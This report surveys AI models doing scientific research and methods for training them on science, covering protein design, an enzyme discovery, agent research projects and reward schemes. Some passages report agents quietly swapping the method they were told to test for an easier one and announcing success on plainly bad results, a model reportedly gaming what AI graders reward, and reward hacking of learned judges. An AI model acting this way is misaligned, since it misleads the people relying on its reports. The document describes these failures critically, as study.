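The scores that companies report for their newer models on other tests have been rising fast. On Terminal-Bench-Science, which covers research tasks that an agent does at a computer, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 52.6% and GPT-6 Astra 64.6% in September, according to Journal du Net's *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* gives 74.6% for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November. That is 22 points above Fable 5.1 in about two months, but Mythos has looser safeguards, so part of the gain could come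 from tasks that Fable declines. In bioinformatics, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 81% on a benchmark from the drug companies Genentech and Roche, and 69% on its hardest questions, according to *Anthropic's Claude Surpasses PhD Experts in Bioinformatics with BioMysteryBench* (2026). On Anthropic's own benchmark, Claude matched experts with doctorates on 76 tasks and beat panels of scientists on 23 harder ones.

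Newer models also do better on at least part of GPT-5's worst chemistry task. In August Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5 a short prompt and raw files from two of a contract laboratory's instruments, an NMR machine and one that separates a mixture and weighs its molecules. eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests* reports that Claude interpreted the two sets of data in 23 and 19 minutes, respectively, and put the compound's purity at 96.4%. This is one sample, and measuring purity is easier than working out an unknown structure, so the result doesn't show that the weakness is gone. But a model that can read an instrument's raw output is far more useful to a chemist than one that answers multiple-choice questions.

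In physics, the best recent results are theoretical. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 solved two open problems (Mowshowitz, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*). One concerns the Hawking–Page transition, in which a hot, empty region of a certain kind of curved space turns into a black hole. Physicists can check such work by calculation, so it is closer to mathematical proof than to laboratory science.

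The plateau that Song and colleagues saw was probably specific to the models of 2024 and 2025, since later models have done much better on similar tests. Nobody outside the AI companies knows how much of the gain came from better base models and how much from new practice tasks in science.

### Proteins that attach to a target

Proteins are chains of amino acids that fold into particular shapes, and many drugs work by attaching to a protein in the body and blocking it. In November, OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its general-purpose models can design proteins by reasoning and writing code. The company tested this in the laboratory with a partner, Onava.

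In the main experiment, the researchers gave GPT-6.2 the structures of five target proteins and marked where a small new protein should attach to each. GPT-6.2 wrote code that generated shapes for the new proteins. A specialised model, SolubleMPNN, then proposed amino acid sequences that should fold into those shapes, and other specialised models helped choose which candidates to make. Infobae's *OpenAI afirmó que GPT-6 diseñó proteínas que se unieron a cinco objetivos* (2026) reports that Onava tested 322 candidates and 35 (10.9%) attached to their target. Every target had at least one success, but more than half of the 35 were for one immune protein, IL-17A, and only one was for TrkA.

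In other experiments, GPT-6.2 replaced SolubleMPNN. The researchers gave it the shape of an existing small protein attached to its target, hid the protein's sequence, and asked it for a new sequence. This worked for 75 of 88 designs against one target, 26 of 42 against another and 8 of 59 against a third. It also worked for 14 of 107 designs based on three unpublished shapes. GPT-6.2 also redesigned the parts of antibodies that bind their targets, and 128 of 182 redesigns still bound.

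GPT-6.2 therefore designed both the shapes and the sequences of proteins, but in separate experiments. OpenAI acknowledges that it has not shown GPT-6 designing a new protein from start to finish without specialised models. Joy Jiao, who leads OpenAI's life sciences research, said specialised systems are still needed for key stages, according to UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets*. People also chose the targets and where on them the proteins should attach.

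Some scientists suspect that the model partly reproduces proteins from its training data, and OpenAI has not disclosed what biological data it used. The experiments with unpublished shapes are the best evidence against this suspicion. For one of these shapes, GPT-6.2 proposed two sequences that differed at 44 positions, and both showed signs of attaching. HeadTopics' *GPT-6シリーズが生物学に特化したAIなしでタンパク質を設計できることが判明、実験室での検証にも成功* (2026), a Japanese report, says that 38 of the 123 successful sequences matched the originals at only 30 to 50% of positions, which plain copying would not produce. But if OpenAI chose to include a large amount of protein data, the model could have learned general patterns from it, and general intelligence would then explain less of the result than it seems to.

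Progress is easier to see in predicting the shape of a whole protein from its sequence, because OpenAI tested several generations of its models on this task. Scores run from 0 to 1. Unrelated proteins usually score below about 0.2, and a score above 0.5 generally means the prediction has the right overall fold. GPT-5.6 averaged 0.16, no better than chance, GPT-6.2 averaged 0.26, and OpenAI's latest internal model averaged 0.38. ESMFold2, a specialised model, averaged 0.93. The general models are improving with each generation, as believers in scale would expect, but they still usually get the fold wrong. ESMFold2 is far ahead because its developers trained it on the data that matters for this task.

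A general model can be useful without matching ESMFold2, since it can run specialised software as a tool. Martin Pačesa, a structural biologist at the University of Zurich, expects specialised models to keep their lead on most individual tasks, according to Kasanmascheff's *OpenAI: GPT-6.2 AI Helped Design Proteins That Bound to Targets*. A general model is more flexible, since a researcher can change its task by changing the prompt, while a specialised model may need new software or more training. In computer tests, OpenAI's internal model already did better than RFdiffusion, a leading specialised model, at building proteins around a required feature. Of its designs, 43.7% met the criteria, against 27.8% of RFdiffusion's.

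Anthropic has reported higher success rates in the laboratory. Claude designed proteins to attach to 15 targets and succeeded with 14, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*, and between 22% and 35% of its designs attached, depending on the set-up. Anthropic puts the usual rate in the field at 10 to 15%. Two outside firms made and tested the proteins. Anthropic's rates aren't comparable with the other company's because the two used different targets. A team that discards more doubtful candidates before testing will also report a higher rate with the same designs.

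Protein design suits AI better than most laboratory work does. Software built on decades of measured structures can predict whether a new design will fold, which gives a quick but imperfect check before anybody makes the protein. Song and colleagues similarly found that models helped most in projects with plenty of well-organised public data. But designing a protein that attaches to a target is only the start of making a drug. The protein can attach without changing what the target does, and finding out whether it is safe and effective takes years.

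### A row of repeats beside an enzyme

Anthropic's gene-editing discovery is a better test of whether a model can find something worth studying. It set up a biology group with its own laboratory in the spring of 2026, and announced the group's first result on 23 September in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026). The enzyme is a reverse transcriptase, which copies RNA into DNA.

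In *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system* (Goel, 2026), researchers asked Claude to search public DNA databases for interesting reverse transcriptases that nobody had described. About 950 agents examined more than 200,000 of these enzymes in 21 hours, narrowed them to about 3,500 and then to 20, and wrote a report on each of the 20. One agent, reading the raw DNA of a virus that infects bacteria, noticed a long row of evenly spaced repeats beside a reverse transcriptase gene. It recognised that the row looked like CRISPR, counted the repeats, measured the gaps between them and searched the literature for earlier reports of them. Anthropic's biologists then confirmed in the laboratory that the repeats produce a series of distinct short RNA molecules.

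Other scientists had already found the enzyme, but Claude noticed the repeats and a neighbouring gene of unknown function. According to The Tribune's *Anthropics Claude makes biomedical breakthrough discovers novel enzyme system*, Amodei said that the team suggested a broad area, Claude found the system and proposed the experiments, and people carried them out. Nobody yet knows what the system does. Amodei suspects that it is a new mechanism for editing genes, but the experiments do not show any editing.

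Gustavo Sudre of King's College London told CNN that this was a real shift, because the model had to judge for itself what was interesting in the data. That is more than the mathematical agents of 2026 had to do. But Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin called it a search for a needle in a haystack, not an imaginative breakthrough. Both descriptions fit. The agent used judgement, but it could recognise the repeats as important because biologists already knew what CRISPR was. The people who studied CRISPR in the 1990s and early 2000s had no such example to compare it with. It is still unknown whether a model would pick out a strange feature that resembles nothing famous. The same search produced 19 other reports, which could help answer this if Anthropic follows them up.

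There is also a dispute about how much Claude did alone. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who recently finished a doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, says his unpublished work describes essentially the same system, and that he had shared drafts with Claude through a private account. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports that he doesn't accuse Anthropic of taking his work deliberately. He thinks it more plausible that the search involved more prior knowledge and human direction than Anthropic's account suggests. Finkelstein makes a similar point, noting that four of the six people who wrote the Anthropic paper are senior molecular biologists. Anthropic says it did not train the model on users' conversations, according to NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?*, and there is no established evidence that it used his work.

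The search took about 210 million tokens, roughly 1/600 of the number OpenAI's agents wrote for their Navier–Stokes proof. With as many tokens as that proof took, Anthropic could repeat the search hundreds of times on other enzyme families. More compute would give biologists many more candidates, but confirming each one takes weeks of laboratory work, and understanding it takes much longer. Sudre said the difficulty is in getting from an interesting pattern to useful knowledge.

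### Experiments in invented worlds

Tests like Song and colleagues' make it hard to tell whether a model worked out an answer or had read something close to it. Rowstron and Chadha (2026), of the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), tried to tell these apart in *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* They built five virtual worlds, for physics, chemistry, ecology, genetics and causal relationships. Each world follows about five rules that do not hold on Earth, so knowledge of real science can mislead a model.

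A model works in each world through a system called Albert, which gives it three to six instruments and splits the work among several agents. A "Theorist" proposes hypotheses and experiments, a "Director" picks an experiment or decides to stop, and a "Technician" runs it. Albert has up to 24 hours to work out the rules. Rowstron and Chadha ran each model three times in each world and counted the rules the model stated exactly.

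Scores rose a lot from Gemini 2.5 Pro to the newest models tested, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and much of the rise came in the six months before June 2026. GPT-5.5 found all five rules in chemistry and all but one in the causal world. Gemini 3.5 Flash found every causal rule but only two of the chemical ones. In ecology, physics and genetics, neither found more than three of the five rules, and there were some that no model found. GPT-5.5 therefore found at most about 18 of the 25 rules.

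These results count against the idea that language models can only repeat what they have read, because no text contained the answers. But the results overstate how useful the models would be to a scientist. Rowstron and Chadha kept the best of each model's three runs, which they could identify only because they knew the rules. They also did not penalize false rules, so a model that proposed ten rules and got three right scored the same as one that proposed only those three. In a real laboratory, somebody would have to find out which of the ten were false. The agents also knew that there were hidden rules and had the instruments to find them, so their project had a fixed aim and was very different from inventing a new theory of gravity.

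In another test by Rowstron and Chadha, Albert had to mix 40 ingredients into the best possible material, with noisy measurements and a penalty for each experiment after the first 15. Letting the agents write code or keep notes on strategy between runs brought little reliable benefit, though Rowstron and Chadha had expected these tools to help. With code, Gemini 3.1 made the best materials on average but used about 159 experiments per run, while GPT-5.4 used about 35. If each experiment took a week and they had to be done one after another, a run would take Gemini 3.1 about three years and GPT-5.4 about eight months. This difference is easy to miss when a simulator returns results immediately, so training on simulated experiments alone could easily produce a model that wastes a laboratory's time.

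### Four research projects and how they ended

Besides finding rules, a researcher writing a whole paper has to choose the question, build the experiment and decide what the result means. In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) tested how far models could get through this process with little help. They kept to machine learning, where a computer can run every experiment. Agents based on Gemini 2.5 Pro read pairs of papers, suggested ideas, and planned and judged the experiments, while Anthropic's Claude Code wrote and ran the programs. The two researchers chose four of the ideas after consulting the scientists who wrote the original papers, and three of the four failed.

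- The first idea was a way for agents to cooperate with partners they had not met. It failed while Claude Code was still building the experiment.
- Another was a way for an agent to plan ahead using a world model. Training stopped after 1% of its steps because it ran into computing limits. Claude Code then replaced the planning method, which was the whole point of the idea, with a simpler standard one that it described as more efficient.
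- A further idea would have changed what a world model learns to predict. The plan assumed that the system could learn from a fixed set of recordings, when the design it was based on has to learn from its own experience.
- The idea that succeeded was a method for detecting jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into breaking its safety rules. The detector measured how much a model's answers varied in meaning. It did not work well, partly because training a model to be safe makes its answers more consistent, and the agents wrote a paper about why.

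Agents4Science, a new conference that required an AI system as first author, accepted 48 of 254 papers, including that one. Three AI reviewers and one person judged it, and most rated it a borderline acceptance. The agents had not noticed that some of their output was faulty until a person pointed it out, and the researchers had to tone down the paper's claims.

Trehan and Chopra trace the failures to several problems. The models used outdated software that was common in their training data, even when the instructions told them not to. They replaced difficult methods with easy ones, lost track of earlier decisions and reported success when the results were plainly bad. They also missed basic flaws, and in one case went on to test a hypothesis even though the standard method they needed for comparison performed 95% below its published level. Four ideas are too few to show how common each problem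 is, but the researchers found similar complaints from others who use such agents.

Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, has had a more famous success with its AI Scientist, a system that does every step from idea to finished paper. *Nature* published an article on it in March 2026. One of the system's papers passed the first round of review for a leading AI conference, The Economist reports, but so did about two-thirds of the human papers, so this is evidence of competent work more than of important work. The paper was also for a workshop, one of the smaller meetings that run alongside a conference and accept papers more readily. And people helped to choose the idea, which is a large part of a researcher's job. Trehan and Chopra note that Sakana's researchers picked three promising ideas from the 40 that the system generated.

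### Which failures newer models have overcome

Trehan and Chopra used models from 2025, and the best models of that November could complete tasks of about two hours and 40 minutes half the time. A year later, Anthropic gave Fable 5.2 an empty folder and asked it to build an operating system. The model coordinated more than 1,000 copies of itself for eight days and produced one that starts up on a laptop, with a login screen and its own drivers, Hindustan Times reports. An agent that kept forgetting its earlier decisions could not have done that, so losing track over a long project no longer looks like a basic limit of language models. However, companies choose their demonstrations, and an operating system gives constant feedback by working or crashing.

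Models also depend less on familiar tools. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick, who studies how people use AI at work, describes asking Fable 5.2 to turn a tiny keyboard with a few light-up keys into a games console. He knew of no public instructions for doing this. The model worked out how by reading the code of the apps that control the keyboard, and all six games worked on the first try. Mollick still found that models do much worse than people at important parts of many tasks, but he no longer attributes this to simple errors.

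These improvements support the case for scale, at least in the loose sense. They took about a year and, as far as anyone outside the companies knows, came from larger models, more practice tasks and better software for running agents.

Poor judgement has lasted longer. According to Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but often misjudges what the user wanted, and most of the feedback on it has been negative. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted that the company has more work to do to make its new models nice to work with. Trehan and Chopra's agents had failed similarly, replacing the method they were supposed to test with an easier one.

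Mowshowitz also says that Astra seems very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user meant, so its work often drifts away from the task. If he is right, the habit of announcing success persists in a different form, and training with AI graders may even encourage it. The problem hardly shows up in general benchmarks. The testing company Artificial Analysis rates Astra level with Fable 5.2, except when Fable runs at its most expensive setting. Yet Mowshowitz recommends Fable 5.2 for difficult, complex or long tasks, and testers quoted by Anthropic praise Mythos 5.2, a version of the same model, for understanding what they intend.

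These are impressions from everyday use and testimonials chosen by a company, not graded research projects, so they can't show how fast judgement is improving. The contrast between the two models does suggest that developers can improve it, but it isn't obvious that more compute would. A user could run a model 50 times on the same project, but somebody would then have to choose among the 50 reports. Trehan and Chopra's agents did this kind of job badly, because they judged experiments by Claude Code's summaries instead of the raw results and so missed plain failures. Those agents used 2025 models, and repeating the four projects with today's models would be a fair test of whether scale has removed the weakness.

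## Methods proposed for training on science itself

Reinforcement learning can teach a model to tell a sound experiment from a failed one only if something grades its attempts, and in science the grading is often slow, noisy or missing. In 2026 researchers tried several ways to provide it. Some used a second language model as the grader. Others trained on predicted results, used statistics to choose which few experiments to run, or connected a model to an automated laboratory. Some of this work changes how a model learns, and the rest keeps the existing training method but uses a new grader.

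### A language model as the judge

When a task has no test, the easiest substitute is to have a strong language model score each attempt against a list of criteria, called a rubric, and use the score as the reward. Kumbhar, Mashetty and colleagues (2026) did this for research plans in *CoGTRL*. A model receives a goal, such as a self-healing coating for offshore structures, and constraints, such as being eco-friendly, and has to write a step-by-step method. No program can check such a plan, and carrying it out could take months.

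Papers usually describe the method that worked and leave out the options the researchers weighed and rejected. Kumbhar and colleagues wanted their models to learn that reasoning too, so they trained them in four steps:

1. A set of language models extracted the goal, constraints and method from 4,990 papers in six fields.
2. GPT-4o wrote the reasoning that might have led to each step of each method. Three language models scored several versions, and the best one went into the training data.
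3. Two small models, with 3 billion parameters each, learned to imitate the reasoning and the steps.
4. In reinforcement learning, the small models wrote several plans for each goal, and OpenAI's o3-mini scored the reasoning and the steps from 1 to 5 on criteria such as plausibility, novelty and feasibility.

GPT-4o generated the "cognitive traces" in the training data after being given the answer, so they are guesses about how researchers might have reasoned. Kumbhar and colleagues know of no dataset of real traces and leave collecting expert-written ones to later work.

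With the scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the reward for a plan is

reward = S + γ × S × σ(T − 0.6) + a term for correct formatting

Here S is the score for the steps, T is the score for the reasoning, γ sets how much the reasoning counts, and σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. For a plan with S = 0.5, the bonus before multiplying by γ is 0.29 if the reasoning is excellent (T = 0.9) and 0.20 if it is poor (T = 0.2). If the steps score zero, the bonus is zero regardless of the reasoning. Without the bonus, scores fell by about 5%.

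The rest is the ordinary training step. Bad plans rarely get exactly the same score, so the model can learn even from problems where it never succeeds.

Kumbhar and colleagues tested the models on 50 machine-learning papers from 2024 and 50 materials-science papers. One of the small models, a version of Meta's Llama, rose from 38.0 to 52.6 points on machine learning and from 42.5 to 55.6 on materials. Reinforcement learning on the steps alone raised it to 48.5 and 50.4. The training brought the small model level with a Llama more than 20 times its size that had not had this training, but GPT-5.4 scored 60.3 and 64.6 without it. The results show that a strong judge can improve a weak model, but they are little evidence of whether a judge could improve the strongest ones.

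Nobody carried out any of the plans, so the reward is a judge's score of the text. That score reflects both the quality of the plan and the judge's mistakes, and reinforcement learning raises it through both. If the judge gives an extra half point to any plan that mentions a computer simulation, a plan with a needless simulation scores higher than an equally good plan without one, and after thousands of updates the model puts simulations everywhere. Researchers call this reward hacking. The laboratory test that passes glowing compounds has the same fault, but it can go wrong in only a few ways, far fewer than a judge that reads free text. Training will tend to reinforce plans that benefit from the judge's mistakes, even if nobody intends it.

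Kumbhar and colleagues told o3-mini not to reward verbosity or unsupported claims. For the final scores they used different judges, based on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which could search the internet. They also tried a second rubric, and the trained models still scored higher. These checks should expose a model that has merely learned o3-mini's quirks, but not one that has learned quirks all language models share, and Song and colleagues found that leading models from different companies often give the same wrong answers.

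Four students, three of them working towards doctorates, compared plans without knowing which model had written them and preferred those from the new method 71% of the time. The final judges agreed with the human experts in 77% of cases. That is decent agreement, but the plans came from small models after fairly short training. Longer training would push a model towards plans that the judges overrate, because those earn points most easily. The students praised the plans for being complete, well organised and clear about causes. A reader can see those qualities on the page, but cannot tell from it whether the coating heals in salt water.

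In code, this is the existing recipe with a judge in place of the verifier, but it counts as a new method because the reward is only another model's opinion. It also can't easily teach a model to value an idea that the judge fails to recognise as good.

### A prediction in place of an experiment

Sometimes a test exists but takes too much computing power to run on every attempt. *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models* (Yang, Sarwar and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in agents that do machine-learning research. The tasks come from Kaggle, a website that runs competitions to build the most accurate predictor for a set of data. An agent writes a program that trains a predictor, and its reward is based on the predictor's quality. One set of chips can write many programs at once, but running them takes more computing resources because each program needs its own isolated machine.

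The researchers therefore had a second copy of the same language model read the task and the program and predict the score. They call this copy a world model, but it is an ordinary language model and has little in common with the designs LeCun proposes. They did not train it during the process. They also ran the programs in about 10% of the groups of attempts and used the real scores to correct the predictions in two ways.

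The first correction deals with bias, meaning errors that do not average out. Each real run gives a predicted score and a true one. The training program fits a curve that never goes down to all the pairs so far, and uses it to correct every prediction. Suppose programs with a predicted score of 0.8 really average 0.5, and those with a predicted score of 0.4 really average 0.35. A gap of 0.4 between two attempts then shrinks to 0.15, and the training signal shrinks with it. The training program refits the curve as new pairs arrive, since the agent's programs change during training.

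The other correction deals with random noise by giving the real runs more weight. Each group with real scores counts ρ times as much as a group with predicted ones, where

ρ = 1 + (current error) / (error at the end of a warm-up phase)

and the error is the average squared difference between the corrected predictions and the real scores. At the end of the warm-up, ρ is 2. With one real group for every nine predicted ones, the real runs then carry 2/11, or 18%, of the weight. If the error later grows ninefold, ρ rises to 10 and the real runs carry 10/19, or 53%. When predictions are poor, the training therefore falls back on reality automatically.

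The table shows results for a model with 9 billion parameters on two sets of competitions that it was not trained on. Scores are percentiles on the original competition leaderboards, so a score of 21.6 means the model did better than about a fifth of the entrants.

| Training | GPU-hours | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 9.6 | 23.9 |
| Real runs only | 1,174 | 18.8 | 31.2 |
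| Predictions only | 330 | 16.1 | 28.0 |
| Predictions with corrected real runs | 349 | 21.6 | 32.8 |

Without the corrections, mixing in the same real runs gave 16.8 and 29.5, little better than predictions alone. Yang, Sarwar and colleagues also proved, under standard assumptions, that training on biased predictions leaves an error that further training can't remove, and that their corrections make this error shrink as training continues. The proof is a reason to expect the method to match training on real runs, but it doesn't explain why the method did slightly better.

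A similar approach worked on a simulated robot arm. Reinforcement learning on real outcomes raised the success rate from 37.4% to 38.3%, and using both predicted and real outcomes raised it to 41.2%.

The correcting curve uses only the predicted score. If the predictor overrates programs that use a fashionable network design, the curve lowers every program with the same predicted score by the same amount, so the fashionable ones keep their advantage. This is the same reward hacking problem, and only the real runs, a tenth of the attempts, counteract it. Yang, Sarwar and colleagues keep those runs, citing earlier work in which real performance fell once training relied too heavily on an imperfect scorer.

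The method could save a lot of time in a slow science. In the earlier invented example, a laboratory took 19 years to grade a million attempts. Testing only a tenth of them would take about two years. But the method works only when results are fairly predictable from the design. A language model can read a training program and guess how well it will do, because the model has read a lot about similar programs. It may have no comparable knowledge of a new molecule.

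This method is the existing recipe with a verifier that uses fewer resources. Real runs still ultimately determine whether an attempt was good, and the update rule changes only in how much weight it gives each group.

### Choosing which experiment to run

A laboratory that can afford only 100 experiments needs to choose them carefully. A language model can suggest plenty of candidates, but the probability it gives each one reflects how typical that candidate is of its training data, which is a poor guide to how well the candidate will perform. *Large Discovery Models* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) adds a statistical model of the evidence to choose among the candidates.

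The system has three parts. The language model proposes candidates. A Gaussian process, which is a standard statistical model, predicts the result for each one from the results of similar candidates, and reports a larger uncertainty the less a candidate resembles anything tested. A formula then combines the two into the value of running the test:

value = predicted result + k × uncertainty

Suppose candidate A resembles several good ones and has a predicted result of 0.70 with an uncertainty of 0.02, while B is unlike anything tested and has a predicted result of 0.60 with an uncertainty of 0.10. If k is 2, A's value is 0.74 and B's is 0.80, so the system tests B, although A would probably do better. Even if B does badly, the test provides information about the unexplored region. After each test, the Gaussian process updates its predictions and the language model receives the new result.

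The chance of choosing a candidate is proportional to the probability that the language model proposes it, multiplied by exp(η × value), where η sets how strongly the evidence affects the choice. If η is 10 and the language model is equally likely to propose A and B, the system is exp(0.6) ≈ 1.8 times as likely to pick B as A. If η is zero, the evidence has no influence. Choosing experiments by prediction and uncertainty, known as Bayesian optimisation, dates back to the 1970s. Adding a language model lets the system propose candidates outside any human-made list. When progress stalls, the language model can also change which features of a candidate the statistical model uses.

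Yu and colleagues tried the system on three problems:

- **A training program.** An agent had to improve a program that trains a small language model for five minutes, with prediction loss as the measure. From a loss of 1.007, a language model on its own reached 0.977 in about 255 runs, and the full system reached 0.934, a reduction 2.4 times as large.
- **Antibodies.** The system searched for the 11 amino acids at the tip of an antibody that would bind best to a target, which allows about 200 trillion sequences. After 200 tests in a simulator, it had found binding energies 18% lower (better) than the language model alone.
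- **Drug molecules.** The system looked for molecules that would block a cancer protein, judged by two predicted properties at once. On a combined measure, its best set of molecules was 62% better than the language model's and 63% better than classical Bayesian optimisation's, with 80 tests each.

The first comparison slightly overstates the system's advantage. In a longer run of 875 experiments, the language model alone reduced the loss to about 0.956. Assuming both started from the same loss, the full system's reduction was only about 1.4 times as large. Most of the changes the system kept were already published techniques, such as the training algorithm Muon. In the antibody test, the system only matched AntBO, a specialised program. Yu and colleagues suggest that the language model had too little knowledge of antibody sequences to propose good ones.

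The experiments that removed one part at a time are more informative. The system did worse when it chose candidates by predicted result alone, ignoring uncertainty, and when it could not change which features it tracked. It did better when it considered more candidates before each five-minute run. Extra inference compute therefore helped even though the number of real tests stayed the same, because the statistical model gave the system a way to use it. This may be the most useful finding for sciences where experiments are slow, although the benefit was small for antibodies.

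Yu and colleagues also used the system to train a model with 9 billion parameters. They recorded which experiments the system rated as worth running at each point, along with short explanations, and trained the model to make the same choices. On the drug problem, the model scored 26.7 on the combined measure, up from 16.5 before training. On four of the five antibody targets, a version trained without any antibody examples did as well as one trained with them. Of the methods described here, this comes closest to a training signal for research judgement, because it teaches which experiment to run next instead of what the answer is. But the choices it teaches come from a statistical model designed to raise a known score.

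All of these tests ran on computers, and Yu and colleagues leave laboratory tests to future work. They also say that their definition of discovery excludes cases in which nobody can yet specify the objective, the search space or the means of evaluation, which covers much of what the sceptics care about. The system is a new method under this report's definition because it adds a way of representing evidence that a larger language model would not supply on its own.

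### A record that can change the question

Yang, Yin and Wu (2026), in *Discovery Foundation Models*, start from the cases that Yu and colleagues exclude. They argue that today's systems search within a problem people have already framed, and that searching cannot reveal a variable missing from the problem's description. Their design, Zetema, keeps a structured record of the current problem, the variables used to describe it, the competing explanations, the evidence, the planned experiments and the remaining budget. The system can revise any part of this record after each result.

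If two explanations predict the same outcome for every measurement the laboratory can make, Zetema would look for a new kind of measurement, since a third explanation would not help. If a result contradicts the favoured theory, it would consider several possible causes, such as a false theory, a faulty instrument or an unknown factor, and look for a test to separate them. Astronomers faced this choice when Mercury strayed from its predicted path. The design also stores lessons about how to do research, but uses them in later projects only after they have helped on tasks other than those they came from. This would be a limited form of continual learning without changing the parameters.

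Yang, Yin and Wu propose seven training objectives, including imitation of past research decisions, prediction of experimental results, and reinforcement learning on a "scientific reward". The reward adds up progress in knowledge, information gained, and the quality of revisions and checks, and subtracts cost and risk. The first term requires a measure of how much knowledge has grown, which the sceptics say is missing. The proposal organises the problem well but doesn't solve it, and they report no model trained this way.

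Their one experimental case is GALILEO, a system that Jiang and colleagues built to design peptides, short chains of amino acids, as drugs. Robots made and tested the candidates over five rounds, and people carried out some specialised measurements. In the second and third rounds GALILEO dropped several families of designs that had done badly, and in the fourth it brought some back based on a revised hypothesis about how the peptides block their target. Two peptides then worked on miniature tissues grown from patients' cells. One reached half its full effect at 18.9 micromolar and the other at 0.74 micromolar, so the second was about 25 times as potent.

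Bringing back a rejected family shows that laboratory results can change a system's strategy as well as its ranking of candidates. But people chose the type of molecule and the goal, and Yang, Yin and Wu caution that the case does not show that a general discovery system exists.

### Laboratories that report back in days

Closed-loop systems, in which a program chooses laboratory experiments and uses the results to choose the next ones, are older than language models. King describes how Eve, the successor to his robot Adam, used machine learning to choose which compounds to test next in the search for drugs, in work published in 2015. Language models can also read an unexpected result and change the plan.

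The best-documented recent case comes from Google. Cutts, Coller and colleagues (2026), in *Aptamers as a sandbox for lab-in-the-loop agentic molecular discovery*, asked agents to design aptamers, short strands of DNA that bind to a particular protein. They chose aptamers for speed. Testing a new protein or antibody takes seven main steps and three to six weeks, but a company can make DNA directly from a list of sequences. One round went as follows:

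1. The agents studied the earlier results and proposed about 1,000 sequences.
2. A supplier made all of them in a single mixture.
3. Researchers mixed the DNA with tiny magnetic beads coated in the target protein, pulled the beads out and washed them.
4. A sequencing machine counted which strands had stuck. The researchers ran each test three times and repeated it with bare beads, to exclude strands that stick to anything.

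Each round took about ten days and cost about $3 per candidate. Over three rounds, the team tested about 4,400 sequences against two proteins, or roughly $13,000 worth at that price. The table shows how many of the newly designed candidates bound to their target.

| Target | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thrombin, a blood-clotting protein | 0 of 167 | 54 of 208 (26%) | 131 of 311 (42%) |
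| Myoglobin, a muscle protein | 20 of 196 (10%) | 9 of 244 (4%) | 184 of 549 (34%) |

Results for myoglobin dropped in the second round. The agents had kept most of their designs in a four-stranded shape that had worked before. In a test against other proteins, 72 of 89 binders also stuck to the wrong target. An agent analysing the counts worked out, without human help, that nearly all of these were four-stranded and were sticking to proteins in general. In the third round the agents gave 72% of the places to other shapes, which produced 180 of the 184 successes.

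Cutts and colleagues also checked whether software could have replaced the experiments. They measured how often nine existing tools ranked a strand that binds myoglobin above one that doesn't. Guessing would give 50%. The tools that took the target protein into account scored between 39% and 50%. The only useful scores, 73% and 76%, came from a program that predicts whether a strand folds stably and has no information about the protein. A language model trained on these tools' scores would have learned nothing useful about binding to myoglobin, which would have left little for real runs to correct.

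Not all of the improvement came from learning. The first thrombin designs failed because of a construction fault that made the ends of the strands stick to the middle, and fixing it accounts for part of the jump to 26%. The team also replaced its general-purpose agents with more specialised software after the first round. The strongest binders were adapted from sequences in earlier papers, and the entirely new designs bound at least several times more weakly.

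*Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* describes a larger project, in which GPT-5 ran experiments in Ginkgo Bioworks' robotic laboratory to make protein cheaply in a mixture of cell ingredients, without living cells. OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers protein synthesis cost* explains that the best mixtures are hard to find by intuition because many ingredients interact. The system cut the cost per gram by 40% compared with the best earlier method and raised the yield by 27%. According to ManufacturingTomorrow, it tested 36,000 mixtures in six cycles, and R&D World reports that this took six months. The protein glows, so a machine could measure the yield directly.

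In both projects, the models worked from results given to them as input and used the loop to solve one problem. Using such a loop to train a model's parameters would be much harder. A full round of the aptamer project would supply enough results for about one training step of the size Khatri and colleagues used (768 attempts). At ten days per step, the more than 7,000 steps they ran would take about 190 years.

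The automated laboratory is a good new verifier. So far the main gains have come from using it with existing models, which fits the case for scale better than the case for new methods. These successes are still rare. In an August 2026 review of the field, Zitnik and colleagues called the loop from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis "still often anecdotal" in biomedicine.

### Which obstacles remain

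The methods make up for different shortages, and each one depends on something that a given science may not have.

| Method | What it improves | What it depends on | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned judge | Gives a score at once, even where no test exists | The judge's opinion being right | New method, though the training code is the same |
| Predicted results with some real runs | Cuts the number of slow or costly tests | Results that a model can roughly predict from the design | Same recipe, cheaper verifier |
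| Search guided by a statistical model | Gets more from each test and allows for noise | A numerical goal, and similar candidates giving similar results | New method |
| Revisable research record | Lets a system change the question | A measure of progress that nobody has yet supplied | New method, untested as training |
| Automated laboratory | Shortens the wait and returns real measurements | A property that a machine can measure on many samples | New verifier for existing models |

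Several of these methods could be combined. A laboratory could test 1,000 candidates chosen by a statistical model and use the results to correct a predictor that grades another 10,000. A judge could score the parts of the project for which no measurement exists. This combination would make it much easier to train models on bounded scientific work, at least in fields like DNA or protein design, where thousands of similar candidates give comparable results.

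Systematic errors remain a problem because somebody has to think of the control that would reveal them, and none of the methods with results so far provides a general way to do that. In the aptamer project, the bare beads caught one such error because researchers already knew that DNA sticks to beads. Testing against other proteins caught another, also because they knew to look for it.

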